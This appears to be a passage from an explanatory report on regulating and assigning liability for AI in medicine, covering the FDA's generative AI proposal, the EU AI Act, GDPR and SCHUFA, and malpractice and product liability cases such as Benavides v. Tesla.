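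The paper grades a function's risk on two scales. One measures what the function does, from giving information to directing the user towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies apply to the FDA, gives several of the agency's examples. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Advice on adjusting a dose of long-acting insulin ranks high, although it only gives information.

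Using two scales avoids the assumption, common since at least 2016, that advice does little harm. The FDA also looks at how an output works in practice. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make advice less directive. A conversation may also drift from general information to telling the user what to do. Tools for patients may rank higher because patients are less able to check the output. Sending everyone to the emergency department counts as harm, as does failing to send someone who needs to go.

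#### Testing competency

Developers usually test medical software by comparing its outputs with known answers. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, reports that the FDA thinks such testing may not suit generative AI, which can respond to almost any input in many acceptable ways. The agency proposes an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. Examiners test a range of skills rather than every possible patient, and then other doctors observe the candidate at work.

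According to Innolitics, the assessment would have two stages:

1. **Benchmarking** tests the finished device, not just the underlying model, on up to ten elements. These include recognising emergencies, staying within its intended scope, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses, and performing equally well for different groups of patients. An agent would also have to stop for a person's approval before taking an irreversible action.
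2. **Clinical confirmation** uses one or more of five methods, depending on the risk. The device might process old cases, run on live cases with its output hidden, or talk to actors playing patients. Clinicians might judge its work on real cases, or researchers might run a prospective study.

The comparison with doctors is limited because software can do well at difficult tasks and still fail at something elementary, as KataGo did, which is unlikely for a doctor who has passed difficult examinations. One of the ten elements is to repeat tests with different wording and longer conversations to catch such failures, though this finds only the weaknesses testers look for.

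For a device that advises clinicians, most of these tests measure only standalone performance. A prospective study could measure team performance, but the FDA says it might not require one in every case. Benchmarking would examine whether how the device communicates encourages automation bias, but it would not give a correction rate.

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before launch covers only one version of a product, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. Lenz (2026) cautions in *Regulating a Moving Target* that some of the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers. Accepting more uncertainty before launch would also expose patients to errors that a study might have found first.

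#### Comments and the position in December 2026

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) says they came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

In its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two scales but objects to the word "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability. The Chamber asks instead for tests of specific tasks, such as recognising when a case needs escalation. It also warns that sharp boundaries between categories would encourage manufacturers to design products around the boundaries instead of the risk.

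The Chamber wants the FDA to consider the whole path from output to clinical action, including whether a person reviews the output and that person's qualifications. This would improve on treating all patient-facing tools alike. But a qualified reviewer who approves every output would still make a device look safer than it is.

Some legal experts also doubt the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. In the United States, states license doctors and the FDA regulates devices, so a software examination modelled on medical training involves both systems. Monitoring is also likely to be contentious. MedTech Dive reports that in an earlier consultation on how AI devices perform in use, patients wanted stronger reporting while device companies preferred existing rules.

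As of December 2026, the discussion paper is only a proposal. A government spokesperson said it would inform future guidance, and Covington estimates that formal policy could be months or years away. The paper does not settle which generative AI functions are devices, or how its two scales relate to the three existing device classes. Until the FDA decides, the Cures Act criteria and the existing device rules apply to generative AI as they do to other software.

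Sources disagree about whether the FDA has already cleared such a device. MedTech Dive reported in September that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics points to UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model for conversation, but an underlying fixed protocol and a clinician's supervision limit what it can do. The two accounts are compatible if UpDoc was not yet on sale, or if MedTech Dive did not count a language model with such a limited role.

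### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, bans a few uses of AI and places its heaviest remaining duties on systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. The second is through Annex I, which lists product laws, including the one for medical devices. An AI system that is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if an outside body must assess the product before sale.

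Human involvement can take a system out of the class only on the Annex III route. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. It must also do one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
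- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a completed assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The Act's recitals illustrate the third item with software that checks whether a teacher has departed from their usual pattern of marking. Such software could be exempt because the teacher has already marked the work. But a teacher who changes every flagged mark without rereading the essay lets the software decide. The provider has to assess the exemption before selling the system, when it may not know how teachers will respond to its flags.

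Many systems cannot use this route, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk if its use is on the list. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. A program that ranks job applicants by predicted performance therefore remains high-risk even if a manager interviews every applicant and often disagrees with the ranking.

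Article 14 of the Act requires high-risk systems to allow effective human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties cover several conditions for effective review, but the Act sets no minimum correction rate.

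The duties are not yet in force for high-risk systems. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I.

#### Medical devices

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent of the Cures Act exemption. Its Rule 11 puts software in class IIa or higher if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class rises to IIb if a decision could lead to serious deterioration or surgery, and to III if it could lead to death or irreversible deterioration. Software stays in these classes even if a doctor reviews its output. Because all of these classes require assessment by an outside body, most AI that advises doctors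 on diagnosis or treatment will also be high-risk under the AI Act, and Article 6(3) cannot exempt it.

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to another part of Annex I, where most of the Act's high-risk duties would not apply to them directly. It also proposed revising Rule 11.

### Solely automated decisions and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

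An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone give each output token approval, according to guidance that European data-protection authorities finalised in 2018. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but the agency explained only in general terms. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

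If that argument had succeeded, the law would have had a gap, because the agency could have withheld the details on the ground that it had not made a decision, and the lender did not know how the score worked and so could not have supplied them. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

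Under the judgment, the classification depends on how people use an output. A score may count as a decision even if its supplier calls it decision support and a human signs every refusal. The Court did not say what share of refusals would be enough to make a score a decision.

### ISO/TS 24971-2

ISO/TS 24971-2, ISO's June 2026 guidance on machine learning in medical devices, helps manufacturers apply ISO 14971 and treats human involvement as one input to a risk assessment. Its annex on autonomy contains the six-level scale that NSF described. A level on that scale has no legal effect by itself. ISO 14971 still requires the manufacturer to estimate the probability and severity of harm, and a product's level of autonomy does not provide either estimate.

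Because the guidance excludes generative AI, it may cover only one of two tools with the same purpose. It covers a conventional model that calculates a risk from laboratory results, but not a language model that estimates the same risk from a doctor's notes. ISO 14971 itself applies to both, so the language model's manufacturer has the same duty to manage risk but less specific guidance on how to do so.

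### One sepsis tool under each set of rules

Suppose a hospital tool uses a conventional machine-learning model to estimate the risk that a patient has sepsis from the diagnoses, laboratory results and hourly vital signs in the patient's record. If the risk passes a threshold, the tool alerts a doctor, who decides whether to start antibiotics, while a second version of the tool orders the antibiotics itself.

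In the United States, the advisory version is a device. In one of its examples, the FDA considers that an alert for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis fails the third and fourth criteria. The tool also fails the first two, because the hourly vital signs count as a pattern. Removing the alarm and showing the score only when a doctor opens the record would probably not help, because sepsis still requires an urgent decision.

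The developer could change how the tool is regulated by changing its task. A tool that used single laboratory results to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis over the next year, so that a doctor could plan preventive care, would resemble the FDA's example of long-term cardiovascular prediction. If it met the other conditions, the FDA might not enforce the device rules for it. In this case the different treatment would reflect a real difference in risk, because the doctor would have weeks to check the prediction.

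The FDA's discussion paper might rank a sepsis tool that used generative AI differently on its two scales, one for how directive the output is and one for the consequences of an error. MedTech Dive reports that the agency gives a risk score as an example of the least directive kind of output, so a sepsis score could rank low on the first scale but high on the second. An alert instructing the doctor to start antibiotics would rank higher on the first scale.

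| Rules | Tool alerts a doctor | Tool orders antibiotics itself |
|---|---|---|
| US device law | Device | Device |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Class IIa or higher | Probably a higher class |
| EU AI Act | High-risk | High-risk |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Depends on how strongly staff rely on the score | Probably a solely automated decision |
| ISO/TS 24971-2 | Covered, at a lower level of autonomy | Covered, at a higher level |

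Under the current text, the AI Act's duties would apply to either version from August 2028. If the hospital also used the tool to decide which emergency patients to see first, the tool could fall under Annex III, and the duties would then apply eight months earlier. The exemption for systems with little influence on decisions would not apply, because predicting a person's health from their data is profiling.

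The GDPR result is the least certain. The SCHUFA judgment concerned credit, and a court might not apply it to a clinical score. If it did, the result would depend on whether doctors draw strongly on the score. The same software could then be making automated decisions on a ward where doctors start treatment after almost every alert, but not on one where they ignore most alerts. The law also restricts solely automated decisions based on health data to cases where the patient gives explicit consent, which someone with severe sepsis may be too ill to do, or where there are reasons of substantial public interest.

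### Whether a nominal reviewer can lower the category

For the sepsis tool, adding a doctor does not remove it from US device regulation or from the AI Act's high-risk class. A less urgent tool gives a different result. The FDA's example of software that recommends a specific antibiotic qualifies for leniency if only one option is appropriate and a professional considers the recommendation. Suppose the software is wrong in 5 per cent of 10,000 cases, and compare the reviewers from the earlier worked example with one who approves everything:

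| Arrangement | Wrong decisions | Position under the FDA's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Software prescribes by itself | 500 | Regulated as a device |
| Doctor approves everything | 500 | Eligible for leniency |
| Doctor corrects 40% of errors and wrongly overrides 2% of right outputs | 490 | Eligible for leniency |
| Doctor corrects 90% of errors and wrongly overrides 2% of right outputs | 240 | Eligible for leniency |

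A reviewer in name only can therefore lower a system's category without lowering its risk. The FDA's criteria require the developer to intend that the doctor review each recommendation and to provide the information needed to do so, but they do not require proof that doctors use that information. A developer who designs a better review also gets no credit for it, because the last three rows of the table have the same legal position.

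The European rules are harder to satisfy by having a person merely sign off on a system's output. Under the GDPR, if a reviewer never changes anything, that is evidence that the decision is automated. The AI Act's exemption from the high-risk category depends on whether the system influences the outcome. Systems that profile people cannot qualify, which rules out many of the systems whose providers might be tempted to add a nominal reviewer. But under the AI Act, too, a high-risk system stays high-risk even if its reviewers catch nearly every error.

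A regulator could reduce the problem by making any lighter treatment depend on measurements of how often professionals correct the system's errors and how often they wrongly override it, though these measurements would be expensive for a low-risk tool. The FDA's guidance already mentions usability testing for some software under the fourth criterion. Adding wrong recommendations to those tests would show whether professionals can both understand the explanation and catch errors.

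## Who is responsible when harm occurs

Device law and the EU's AI Act set conditions that a system must meet before anyone uses it. Liability law applies after someone has been harmed, when a court has to decide who pays. A doctor's review can put a product in a lighter regulatory category, but it can also make the doctor the one an injured patient sues.

### One missed melanoma

Being responsible for harm can mean having caused it, taking the blame, owing compensation, or being able to prevent it from happening again. Suppose a tool gives a cancerous mole a score of 3 per cent. In one clinic, a clinician sees the score and sends the patient home. In another, a nurse photographs the mole and, without a clinician looking at it, the tool tells the patient that no biopsy is needed.

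| | Decision support | Autonomous system |
|---|---|---|
| Who caused the harm | The developer, through the wrong score, and the clinician who relied on it | The developer, through the wrong result, and the clinic that let it take effect |
| Who gets the blame | Probably the clinician, whose name is in the record | The developer or the clinic, or perhaps the nurse |
| Who may owe compensation | The clinician or their employer if the decision was careless, and the developer if the tool was defective | The developer if the system was defective, and the clinic if it chose or ran the system carelessly |
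| Who can prevent a repeat | The developer can change the model, and the clinic can change how staff use it | The developer can change the model, and the clinic can add a review or stop using it |

A clinician who uses a decision-support system to assess moles may have to pay compensation for an error, but can do little to prevent the next one beyond examining moles more carefully. If the same fault affects 100 clinics, only the developer can repair it in all of them. Making the clinician pay compensates one patient but may not reduce the risk to others.

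### Negligence, defective products and hospitals

A patient who sues a clinician for negligence has to show that the clinician owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused harm. Saenz, Harned and colleagues (2023) explain in *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* that courts usually judge the standard by medical custom, or by what was reasonable given medical knowledge at the time.

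The US judge Learned Hand put the general idea of negligence into a formula in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < PL

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. PL is close to the definition of risk used for medical devices. Suppose that a second look at each low-scoring mole costs $20 and would prevent a $500,000 loss for one patient in 10,000. PL is then $50, so leaving out the second look would be negligent. Courts rarely do this sum, and in medical cases they rely more on what other doctors do.

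Product liability concerns the product, not the clinician's conduct. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect in the product's manufacture, design or warnings, often without proof of carelessness. But one wrong output does not prove a defect. LumineticsCore missed about 13 per cent of people with diabetic retinopathy in its trial, and US regulators knew this when they authorised it. A patient whose disease it missed would have to show more, such as that the developer could reasonably have used a safer design.

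The developer can also be negligent. Saenz and colleagues give the example of a company that fails to keep its test data separate from its training data, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. Iong (2026), in *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, points out that when a system keeps learning after sale, its developer may argue that the fault arose later, from new data.

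In the United States, involving a doctor can also protect the manufacturer. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a drug or medical device usually meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who is expected to advise the patient. The doctrine suits an advisory tool but fits poorly when a system gives its result straight to the patient, because no doctor is there to advise them.

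Hospitals can be liable for their employees' negligence and for their own, such as buying an unsuitable tool or leaving too little time to check it. Iong describes a proposal to go further and give healthcare providers a duty of safe care that they cannot delegate to a machine. A hospital would then be liable for an autonomous system much as it is for its staff. This would give the patient a defendant able to pay compensation, but it could discourage hospitals from adopting useful systems.

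Contracts can also change who pays. According to Saenz and colleagues, developers may cap what they owe a hospital, or require the hospital to cover their losses when its staff are at fault. A hospital could therefore pay for an error that a court blames mostly on the software.

### The clinician's double exposure

A clinician can face a lawsuit for following wrong advice and for rejecting right advice. Saenz and colleagues describe a scheme by the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen, with eight combinations of advice and response. Four of them harm the patient:

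| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Predicted outcome in court |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and standard care | Rejects it | Liable |
| Wrong, and not standard care | Follows it | Liable |
| Right, but not standard care | Rejects it | Not liable |
| Wrong, but standard care | Follows it | Not liable |

On this analysis, the doctor's legally safest course is to give standard care whatever the AI recommends. In the third row, the patient is harmed because the doctor rejects an unusual treatment that would have worked, but the doctor has done what most colleagues would do. A doctor who wants to avoid lawsuits would therefore use the AI only to confirm ordinary practice, and would lose its benefit for unusual patients.

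Mock jurors' judgments differ somewhat from the scheme's predictions. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave about 2,000 US adults a scenario in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and the patient was harmed. Participants judged the doctor less liable for accepting advice to give standard care. Rejecting advice to give non-standard care did not similarly protect the doctor, even though the doctor then gave standard care. Saenz and colleagues add that mock jurors often excused doctors who had followed wrong, non-standard advice.

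In a later experiment, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 US adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer (*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*). The radiologist's error was the same each time, but the AI's output varied.

| AI's output | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
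|---|---|---|
| No AI used | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI flagged it | 73% | 79% |

Jurors were 14 to 17 percentage points more likely to side against a radiologist who rejected a correct AI flag than against one who used no AI. Agreeing with a wrong all-clear made no clear difference. These jurors seem to have taken the AI's warning as proof that a careful reader would have seen the problem. They might be more forgiving if they learned how many false alarms the system raises, since a radiologist who dismisses 20 flags may be right about 19 of them.

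These participants read short descriptions and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury. Saenz and colleagues expect judges to dismiss many cases in the doctor's favour before trial, and they think following a rigorously validated autonomous system should lower a doctor's legal risk. One of them worked for Digital Diagnostics, which makes such a system.

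The standard of care may also change. Saenz and colleagues report that the American Diabetes Association's standards already accepted some autonomous eye examinations in 2020. Iong notes that once a tool becomes part of standard care, a doctor could be negligent for failing to use it.

### Clinicians, developers, or both

Traditionally, clinicians are held responsible for decisions because they make them. Iong largely accepts this for advisory tools and treats the AI's recommendation as one input to the doctor's own judgement. The doctor can examine the patient and ask questions, and the patient knows whom to hold to account. For more autonomous systems, Iong would place liability on the organisations that build and deploy them, backed by insurance.

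*Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) argues against making the doctor solely liable, even when the system only gives advice. It argues that an X-ray machine records the patient's state, whereas a decision-support system combines patient data with medical knowledge to produce a recommendation that a doctor could follow without further thought. It gives the hypothetical example of a clinic that introduces an accurate sepsis tool, makes its doctors "controllers" of the output, and gives them more patients because reviewing is quicker. If the doctors then approve a wrong recommendation, the clinic's workflow is part of the cause.

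This is a reason to look at control instead of job titles. The doctor in the earlier example, who has 80 recommendations to approve before lunch, may have barely more control over each one than a doctor whose name appears on orders that a system sends automatically. Yet under Iong's division, the first doctor would carry the main liability and the second might carry none.

Many US provider groups told the FDA, in comments on its generative AI proposal, that developers should take responsibility because they are best equipped to evaluate the tools, Vaidya (2026) reported on 22 October in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. The American Medical Association has held a narrower version of this view since 2019, when it adopted a policy that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for misdiagnoses and insure against them.

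Industry comments on the same proposal put more weight on the person using the device. The US Chamber of Commerce asked the FDA to take account of human review. Its request concerns regulation, not liability, but the more regulators count human review in a device's favor, the easier it becomes to blame the reviewer for harm. Developers differ on who should be responsible, and Digital Diagnostics has said that it accepts liability for LumineticsCore's diagnoses when clinics use the system as directed.

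Both sides would benefit financially from their own proposals. The providers' argument is strongest when the fault is in the model, because a developer can test thousands of cases and see errors from many hospitals, while a doctor sees one patient at a time. It is much weaker when the cause is a dirty camera lens or an overloaded ward, which the developer may never hear about.

Sharing liability allows for both kinds of fault, but it can weaken the incentive to prevent either. In the earlier example, a second look costs $20 and prevents an average loss of $50. A clinic that expects to pay only a third of the damages would spend $20 to avoid paying about $17, so skipping the second look would be cheaper. Strict liability for the whole loss would make the second look worthwhile, but the payer would also bear the cost of errors that no reasonable precaution could have prevented.

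A compensation fund avoids arguments over fault. New Zealand pays for many treatment injuries through a public scheme, and patients who qualify generally cannot sue for damages. They get help sooner, but someone else must then make sure the cause is found and fixed. Iong also discusses making the AI a legal person that patients could sue. No jurisdiction has adopted this, and it could let the people who built or chose the system escape responsibility.

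### What Utah agreed not to enforce

Utah's prescription-renewal pilot separates professional discipline from compensation. An abstract of *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* says the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic if the company keeps to its contract. The agreement that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed is more specific about who gets relief:

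| Who | What the state will not enforce | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Rules on unlawful conduct, including acting without a licence, when its AI authorises a renewal | Lawsuits by patients, privacy law and federal law |
| A doctor who is only the named prescriber | Rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct, for that act alone | Lawsuits by patients |

The waiver covers a doctor who relies on the AI without direct contact with the patient or another healthcare provider. If Doctronic breaks the agreement and cannot offer an adequate plan to fix the breach, the waiver ends and the licensing division can pursue its usual remedies. Doctronic must cover any claims against the state offices that result from its work in the pilot.

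In its FAQ, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that the agreements are not a liability shield. Every prescription is issued under a licensed doctor's name, and companies must insure themselves or buy malpractice cover that includes AI. The FAQ also says that the licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched". This appears to conflict with the waiver, which suspends enforcement of some of those standards for the named prescriber.

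A second conflict concerns companies' terms for users. The FAQ says that these terms may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, but *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* reported in March that Doctronic's terms did disclaim liability for the system. The company may have changed its terms since, or the state may consider the disclaimer narrow enough.

The agreement also leaves a court to decide what standard to apply. If a doctor approves a renewal after reading the case, as in the pilot's first phase, the patient can bring an ordinary malpractice claim. In a later phase, the named doctor may never have seen the case. The patient could argue that the doctor was negligent to let their name be used on a prescription they had not read, that the software was defective, or that Doctronic owed the same care as a doctor. The agreement preserves all of these claims but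 does not determine which would succeed.

### Elish's crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it. A doctor whose name is on a prescription they never read is in a similar position.

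One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control-room light showed only that the valve had received the command to close. The operators took this to mean that it had closed, and many early accounts blamed them. Giorgetti and colleagues apply an earlier phrase from Elish and Tim Hwang, "liability sponge", to doctors who supervise AI. They warn that such a doctor may bear more than a fair share of the liability, which would protect the manufacturer or a hospital that designed an unworkable process.

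In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. US crash investigators had found that the driver's inattention was the probable cause, but they also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly.

The natural objection to Elish is that people take less care when they face no consequences for failing. A radiologist who can always blame the software may think it pointless to check its output properly. *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, offers some experimental support for this. Students did a simulated flight task with an imperfect automated aid, and those who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-related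 errors.

But these students could check the aid against reliable instruments. Accountability can make people consult such instruments only where they exist. The threat of a lawsuit is also less targeted than a requirement to explain a decision. Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020) reviewed the research in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* and concluded that most studies found no link between greater liability risk and better care.

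The objection is therefore persuasive when the clinician had the scan, the time and the authority to disagree but did not look at the scan, though it fails when the clinician had only a few seconds and a summary written by the model.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A well-known recent verdict on shared control concerns a car crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S with Autopilot through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles per hour while reaching for a dropped phone. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

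Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame. The court largely rejected that argument before trial, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. In its opinion, the court mentioned a 2016 Tesla advertising video that included a statement close to Elish's argument: "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons".

In August 2025, the jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla, as Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025) sets out. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the damages against Tesla:

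| Part of the award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides' estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million |

Punitive damages are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. Tesla owes $42.6 million in compensation, its 33 per cent share of a loss of about $129 million. Although the jury assigned Tesla a third of the fault, the punitive damages bring the amount it owes to about three-quarters of all the money in the verdict.

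The victims' lawyers said the car should have blocked Autopilot on that road, used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and braked automatically for obstacles outside the lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, replies that these safeguards were not standard in 2019 and that McGee was overriding the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator. It adds that braking for objects outside the lane could make a car stop for nonexistent hazards and cause a rear-end crash.

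The brief's best point is about the accelerator, because a camera or a road restriction might not have stopped a driver who was pressing the pedal. The claim about standard practice is a weaker reason to excuse Tesla altogether. Since 2017, General Motors had sold a car that limited its hands-free system to mapped highways and used a camera to monitor the driver. Another question under Florida law is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and a design can be reasonable before most manufacturers have adopted it.

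The Chamber also warns that such verdicts punish a company for adding one safety feature without adding more, and will lead manufacturers to leave new features out. Manufacturers could do that, or they could fit the camera, as the victims' lawyers wanted.

The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of those three states asked the court in July to overturn the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That would be about $128 million, based on Tesla's share of the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending. The verdict could still be overturned, so it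 is not yet a settled rule about driver assistance.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, will make it easier to sue a developer. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Products already on the market by then stay under the 1985 directive.

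Liability under both directives is strict. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. The new directive changes how this works for software:

- It expressly makes software a product, whether the buyer installs it or uses it over the internet. Free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.
- A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that an update introduces, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety, while the product is under its control.
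- In judging whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale.
- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely.

The last two changes matter most for a patient who has only a wrong result and no access to the model. The rules on updates also address part of Iong's concern about systems that change after sale.

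Another rule kept from the old directive applies to decision support. A manufacturer owes an injured person the same compensation even if a third party also contributed to the damage. If a defective score and a careless clinician together cause a missed melanoma, the developer may have to pay the patient in full, and can then try to recover part of this from the clinician or clinic. The developer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the patient.

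The directive does not make developers liable for every error, because a tool that misses 13 per cent of cases may still be as safe as people are entitled to expect. Manufacturers can also generally avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may limit that defence. Clinicians and hospitals remain subject to national negligence law. The EU has withdrawn a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made some fault-based claims easier.

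### How the threat of liability changes risk

People change how they use a tool when they expect a lawsuit. The event tree shows how much this can matter. The table covers three hypothetical ways a clinician might respond, using 10,000 cases. The first row repeats the careful reviewer from the earlier example.

| Clinician's response | Correction rate (d) | Wrongful override rate (w) | Errors if the model is wrong in 5% of cases | Errors if it is wrong in 1% |
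|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each case on its merits | 90% | 2% | 240 | 208 |
| Defers, for fear of rejecting right advice | 40% | 0.5% | 348 | 110 |
| Overrides often, for fear of following wrong advice | 95% | 10% | 975 | 995 |

The experiments with mock jurors suggest that clinicians have more reason to defer to an AI than to override it, at least when it flags a disease. Deferring raises the number of errors with the weaker model but nearly halves it with the better one. A rule that pushes clinicians to defer can therefore be harmful for one product and useful for another, and a court cannot set a separate rule for each.

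The errors in the last row may be milder. A doctor who fears missing a melanoma will mostly override reassuring scores, leading to unnecessary biopsies. Patients rarely sue over these, so liability gives the doctor little reason to take them into account.

Refusing to use a tool is safer for the clinician only while the tool is not standard care, and it can deprive patients of a benefit. AI-supported reading in the MASAI trial found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than standard reading. If fear of lawsuits kept a similar programme from using it, about 140 more cancers per 100,000 women would be missed at that screening. Those patients would be unlikely to sue, because they would not know that AI-supported reading might have found their cancer.

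Developers also respond to liability. A company that pays for missed diseases but not for false alarms can protect itself by lowering its alert threshold, but this produces more alerts that staff learn to ignore. It can also require a clinician's approval mainly so that it can say someone else made the decision. Where the law lets that approval shift the cost of errors away from the company, the company has less reason to find out how many errors the clinician catches.
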